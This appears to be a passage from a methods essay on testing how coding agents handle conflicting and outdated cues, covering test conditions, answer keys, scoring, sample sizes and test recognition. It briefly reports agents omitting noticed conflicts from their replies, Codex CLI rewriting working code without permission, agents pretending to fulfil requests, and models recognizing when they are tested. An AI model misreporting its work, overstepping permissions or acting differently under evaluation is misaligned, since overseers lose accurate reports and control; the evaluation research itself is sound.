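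ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for putting TCAS first. The controller may not know what instructions TCAS has given the crew, and the instructions to the two aircraft are designed as a pair, so a pilot who does the opposite may steer into the other aircraft. Both reasons follow from how the system works rather than from accident counts. According to the FAA, the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. Investigators can make that claim because they had second-by-second recordings from both aircraft and knew what instructions TCAS had given each crew. No comparable records of the Amazon incident are public.

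Under the rule, TCAS takes precedence over the controller only when it orders a manoeuvre, because by then the controller has failed to keep the aircraft apart and there may be no time to ask. Otherwise, pilots take their routes and altitudes from controllers, and when TCAS announces only "traffic", they are supposed to look for the other aircraft and wait. OpenAI's ranking for its models, by contrast, gives tool output no authority of its own, so a model could follow an instrument over a person only if someone with authority had said so in advance.

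## How to test an agent's handling of conflicting and stale cues

Accident reports and repositories show that agents meet outdated and contradictory cues in real work, but they don't show how an agent weighs one cue against another. Controlled tests can, though some are too easy to score well on. In Xu and Wu's projects, for example, an agent that blindly copied the code would have got every choice right. A test based on the cue-conflict method could avoid this problem by measuring how an agent uses each cue alone, putting the cues in conflict, and making each source correct in a known share of cases.

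### Each cue alone, then both together

The test needs four versions of the warehouse project. In the first, CLAUDE.md has a line about print, but no existing module produces messages. In the second, the modules use the logger, but CLAUDE.md doesn't mention messages. The third has both the line and the modules, so the cues conflict. The fourth has neither, which shows what the agent does by default. The feature request is the same each time, and a program checks whether the new code uses print or the logger. As in Xu and Wu's experiment, half of the projects swap the two conventions to cancel out the agent's own preference.

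The single-cue versions matter because an agent may not follow a cue in a conflict simply because that cue is weak, as may have happened with the code in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues. When the cues agree, an agent can ignore one without anyone noticing, as with the robot policy that Xie and Alanwar tested, so the conflict version matters too.

The experimenters then vary four properties of the written line:

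| Property | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nine of ten other lines in the file match the code | Five of ten match |
| Age | Somebody wrote the line last week | Somebody wrote it two years ago |
| Authority | The line arrives as an instruction | The line arrives as tool output |
| Position | The agent receives the line before the code | The agent receives it after the code |

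Some of these properties normally go together. An instruction file, for example, usually has more authority than the code and appears earlier. To separate the effects of authority and position, the test software has to deliver the same line in different roles and places, as in WhoWins. Laddha and colleagues also tested every instruction alone and assigned each option to each source equally often, so that a popular option couldn't make its source look influential.

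The projects should also include old lines that are right and recent lines that are wrong. Otherwise an agent could do well by distrusting everything old.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent uses print and the logger equally often when it has neither cue. It follows the document 95% of the time when it has only the document, and the code 90% of the time when it has only the code. The additive log-odds model from the experiments on vision-language models then predicts what should happen in a conflict:

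| Condition | Document followed | Log-odds in favour of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 95% | 2.94 |
| Code alone | Not applicable (code followed 90%) | −2.20 |
| Conflict, predicted | 68% | 0.75 |
| Conflict, observed | 90% | 2.20 |

(The prediction is 2.94 minus 2.20, calculated before rounding.) The observed log-odds exceed the prediction by 1.45, which is the agent's bias towards documents. This bias multiplies the odds by about 4, from roughly 2:1 to 9:1.

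If the agent prefers one option even without a cue, both single-cue measurements include that preference, so the experimenters have to subtract it once. For example, if the agent chose the document's option 60% of the time without a cue, the predicted log-odds would fall by 0.41, and the agent should follow the document in only 58% of conflicts.

A single conflict condition doesn't show what form the bias takes. The agent might add a constant 1.45 in favour of any document, or it might multiply the document's evidence by about 1.5. Either would produce the 90%. Experimenters can distinguish them by making the document vaguer, so that the agent follows it only 80% of the time when it is the only cue. An unbiased agent should then follow it in 31% of conflicts, an agent with the constant bias in 65%, and an agent that multiplies the evidence in 47%. This is a reason to test several strengths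 of each cue, as Barua and colleagues did with six levels of damage to pictures and passages.

The model may also fail for agents, because it describes the probabilities of two answers in a single reply, whereas an agent chooses after many steps. An agent that always took the more probable option could follow the document in every conflict without any bias. The 1.45 therefore departs from the model's prediction, but that departure may not be a fault.

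### Why matching the prediction is not enough

An agent that follows the document in 68% of conflicts is using the two cues together the same way it uses them separately. But it may be wrong to rely on either cue as much as it does. Suppose documents of this kind are right 60% of the time, code is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The code is then right in 86% of conflicts. An agent that follows the document in 68% of conflicts, but can't tell when the document is right, would be right only 37% of the time. If it can't find out more, it should always follow the code.

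The test therefore needs an answer key. One possible design uses four kinds of project in equal numbers. In the versions where the file's line is about print and the code uses the logger, they look like this:

| Case | What the project's history shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| File outdated | The team switched to the logger after writing the line | Use the logger |
| Code outdated | The team has just decided to return to print and is converting the modules | Use print |
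| Unsettled | Two programmers changed the file and the code on the same day and gave no reasons | Ask |
| No conflict | Somebody has already corrected the line, so both sources call for the logger | Use the logger without asking |

An agent that always follows the file gets half of these cases right, and so does one that always follows the code. An agent that always asks gets a quarter right. An agent that always follows the newer source would still score too well, so some projects should include a recent spelling correction to the outdated line. The outdated line then has the newer date, so the agent has to check what changed as well as when.

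The overall score depends on how many projects of each kind the experimenters include, and nobody knows the proportions in real use. The results for each kind are therefore more informative than the overall score.

Test cases with no settled answer are hard to write because a careful reader may find a clue that settles the answer and that the writer overlooked. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) has 541 examples from saved memories. In some, the right answer depends on a circumstance that the question leaves out. In others, the user keeps taking up and dropping a habit, or sources such as the user's own account and an official record give different values.

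The cases without a conflict should include sources that differ only in harmless ways, such as wording or level of detail. The grading rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) do not count these differences as conflicts. Without such cases, an agent that treated every difference as a contradiction would get a perfect score for detecting conflicts.

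Conflicts between people's wishes need a separate answer key from conflicts over facts. If the company wants English and the customer wants French, neither wish is true or false, so the right answer comes from a published ranking of authority, not from how often each source is correct. An average score over both kinds of conflict could hide that an agent obeys the ranking perfectly but never notices an outdated fact.

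### Six scores

Handling a conflict well involves several steps, and an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next. The test should therefore have separate scores:

| Score | What counts as success | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent connects the line with the code that contradicts it | All conflicts |
| Choosing | The new code uses the right convention | Conflicts that the history settles |
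| Checking | The agent reads the history before it writes the code | Conflicts that the history settles |
| Asking | The agent asks which convention the team wants | Unsettled conflicts; questions elsewhere count as errors |
| Telling | The final reply names the contradiction and the agent's choice | All conflicts |
| Repairing | The agent corrects the outdated line if it has permission, and otherwise suggests the correction | Projects with an outdated file |

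*ClashBench* (2026), a test of agents that compete for computing resources, has suitably strict definitions of noticing and of telling the user. An error message in the tool output doesn't count as noticing unless the agent interprets it, and private reasoning doesn't count as telling the user. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes between agents that explain why a request is impossible, agents that silently change it, and agents that pretend to have fulfilled it.

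Task success measures at most the agent's choice between cues, and it measures that imperfectly. An agent that guesses between two conventions is right half the time, and a program can pass its tests with either one. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, success rates did not show the useless test runs or the missing reports.

Noticing an outdated cue and reporting it need separate scores. In aghub, Claude Haiku 5.5 often noted during its work that the layout differed from CLAUDE.md, but its final replies almost never mentioned this. In 22 of its 120 runs, it reported other outdated parts of the file and often explained that it had left the file alone because updating it wasn't part of fixing the bug. Agents mentioned the instruction file before using an old path in only 2 of 133 runs, so a reader of the record usually couldn't tell where the path had come from.

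A fair test of whether an agent tells the user about a conflicting or stale cue has to let the agent write a message after it acts. When the agents Pandey tested acted through a tool, they produced no accompanying text in 98.8% of runs. If a test stops at the tool call, low scores may partly reflect the test's format.

The repair score also needs limits, because an agent can repair the wrong source without permission, as Codex CLI did when it rewrote working code to match AGENTS.md. To test whether a repair was useful, experimenters could run a second session in which a new agent gets the same project and a task that involves the same line, then check whether it runs into the old problem.

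### When to check and when to ask

Whether an agent should check depends on how much effort checking takes and on how likely and harmful an error would be. To vary the effort, experimenters can let the agent read the project's history with a single command in one version of the test, and remove the history in another so that only the user knows the answer. To make an error more harmful, they can use a convention about amounts of money instead of one about messages.

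In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of routine operation, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They kept each environment fixed and varied how clearly the request stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would affect shared systems. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they hardly responded to the potential damage, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. The study used fairly small models, so stronger ones may be more careful.

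Ji and colleagues also found that how often an agent asks questions depends on the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. Testers should therefore report both the model and the software, and give the agent an obvious way to ask.

Checking and asking are different skills, and existing benchmarks tend to test one or the other. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find facts that the project contains but the user doesn't know. In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so simply retrying would charge customers twice. The success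 rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial requests like this one than with complete instructions. Many failures happened because the agent never opened the record containing the missing fact, or saw the evidence and didn't use it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested the opposite situation, in which only a person has the answer. They put three to five obstacles into each of 300 programming and database tasks, and 22% of the obstacles were contradictions. For example, one source grants administrators a special privilege and another denies it. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time when given all the answers in advance, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The comparison is useful because it separates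 the ability to do the task from the ability to recognize what is missing, though the models date from early 2026 and the rates may be out of date.

The benchmark's Ask-F1 score combines the share of questions that were relevant (precision) with the share of obstacles the agent resolved (recall):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five obstacles has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores about 15%. But every task in the benchmark requires questions, so an agent can do well without ever recognizing that it has enough information to continue.

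A test needs clear requests as well as vague ones to measure whether an agent asks unnecessary questions. *CLEAT* (2026) compares how often agents ask about vague requests with how often they correctly decide whether to ask across both kinds, and finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ considerably in accuracy. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models deciding for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while an older method based on disagreements between several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones.

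The instructions given to an agent also affect what a test measures. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a system prompt that tells the agent to ask when something is ambiguous, so its results show how well agents ask when prompted but provide little evidence of whether they would ask unprompted. An agent can ask a good question and still write bad code, so *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores clarification and implementation separately.

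For stale cues, the same test needs some conflicts that the agent can resolve by checking the project and some that only a person can resolve. The agent should lose points if it asks the user something it could have found in the project's history, or if it keeps searching the history when the answer isn't there.

### Baselines near 100% and unnatural conflicts

The bias calculation becomes unreliable when an agent almost always follows a cue presented alone. The log-odds are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, a difference of 2.3, which is larger than the entire bias in the worked example. If an agent follows a document in all 100 of its runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere above 97%, so the log-odds have no useful upper limit. The tester can fix this by weakening the cue until the agent sometimes departs from it, for instance by wording the line less definitely or having some modules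 use the other convention.

Some tests are also weak because they use artificial conflicts. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), on agents that operate a computer screen, includes the instruction "Click the Outlook icon, but do not touch the screen." An agent may easily detect this contradiction and still miss an old line about print, because that line makes sense on its own and became outdated only when the project changed.

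Real project histories provide better material, such as the outdated lines Mehtiyev and colleagues used. Experimenters can restore a project to a date when such a line was stale. Recent or private projects are better for this, because a model may have seen the later correction in training. Trinh and colleagues wrote their conflicts by hand and had people review every task for realism in five or six rounds.

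### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may check more carefully or report more problems than it would in ordinary work, and current models can often tell. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given a random test record and a random real one, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

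Experimenters can check whether their own test is recognizable by applying this method to a mix of its records and real sessions. The real sessions should come from the same model family as the model being tested. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the real records accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, so scores can partly reflect writing style if the set mixes model families.

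A model that can recognize a test may not think about it while working, and may not act differently if it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

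A common precaution is to search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, remove those runs and repeat the analysis. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), these made up less than 5% of runs in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and they didn't explain the main result. However, this search misses any suspicion the agent doesn't state in its reasoning.

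Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The internal difference may partly reflect subject matter, which also differed between the test questions and the conversations. Even so, the absence of any mention of a test in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it believed the situation was real. A better check would be to compare its test scores with its scores on similar conflicts from volunteers' recorded sessions.

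### Errors in grading

Programs can score which convention an agent chose, which commands it ran and how it changed files. Scoring whether it noticed a conflict or stale cue and said so usually requires reading its text, and researchers often use another language model for this. Ji and colleagues used one to sort runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and other endings. A person who labelled 100 of these runs without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model on 85 and found 7 unclear. The model had classified 6 of the 51 messages that the person considered questions as refusals, which would make an agent look less willing to ask than it is.

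The program Mehtiyev and colleagues used to detect old paths at first missed some that an agent had entered after changing folders, and correcting the program changed the results of 19 runs. Such mistakes are possible in any program, so it is worth checking a sample from every condition by hand, with the condition hidden from the labeller.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent follows the document in 50% of conflicts when the line is old and 60% when it is new. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

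n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per condition. For 50% and 55%, it gives about 1,560.

The four properties with two settings each make 16 combinations, so 385 runs of each would total 6,160. But to estimate the average effect of one property, experimenters can pool the eight combinations that share a setting, so about 49 runs per combination are enough. Testing whether the effect of age depends on authority takes about four times as many runs if the effect of age differs by 10 percentage points between the two authority settings.

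The bias calculation also needs large samples, because it combines errors from three measurements. With 400 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the bias of 1.45 would run from about 0.8 to 2.1. With 40 runs per condition, it would run from −0.6 to 3.5, so the agent might have no bias.

Runs of the same project aren't independent, since a project that misleads an agent once will probably mislead it again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per project and ρ is the correlation between them. If 40 projects have ten runs each and ρ is 0.3, the 400 runs are equivalent to only about 108 independent ones. Repeating the same 40 projects more times could never raise that number above about 133. Experimenters need to add projects or run both conditions on the same projects, which largely cancels out differences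 in difficulty.

Treating related results as independent can create false findings. In the preliminary data of *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models reviewed the same proposed changes. An effect of code quality looked significant (p = 0.044) when the researchers treated all the reviews as independent, but the p-value rose to 0.19 when they grouped the reviews by proposed change and to 0.25 when they grouped them by project.

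*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that with so few groups the standard statistical corrections still underestimate the uncertainty. Similarly, Mehtiyev and colleagues tested only three lines, so their 732 runs are much better evidence about those lines than about outdated lines in general.

Repetition is still useful for measuring an agent's own randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points on a benchmark takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36.

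### A human comparison group

Experimenters could give programmers the same projects, requests, files and tools as the agents, then measure how they use each cue alone, what they choose when cues conflict, and the other five scores. This would show whether a bias towards documents is unique to AI agents. If programmers also followed the file 90% of the time where the additive model predicts 68%, the agents' behaviour would look more like a common way of treating written rules than a defect of the models.

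Having experienced programmers try the same cases would also help reveal flaws in the test. If they disagree about a case marked as settled in the answer key, the key is probably wrong or the history too vague. If nearly all of them spot a contradiction immediately, it may be too obvious to resemble those in real projects. They could also show how much checking is reasonable, since an agent that reads the whole history before writing one message may be more thorough than its users would want.

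Comparing agents with programmers wouldn't show which behavior is correct, because people overlook outdated instructions too. It would also require better records than ordinary work provides. Mehtiyev and colleagues note that a developer may work around an outdated reference without leaving a trace, whereas an agent's workaround appears in its tool calls. The experimenters would therefore have to record the programmers' screens and commands, and ask them afterwards what they had noticed, because asking during the task would draw attention to the conflict.

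People also remember earlier tasks, while an agent can start each project afresh. A programmer who has found one outdated line will look for others. Each person should therefore see only a few conflicts, mixed in random order with ordinary tasks, and the experimenters should analyse the first conflict separately. If 48 programmers each made eight decisions, the total of 384 would be close to the number needed for one condition, but it would provide less information than 384 independent decisions because decisions by the same person are related.
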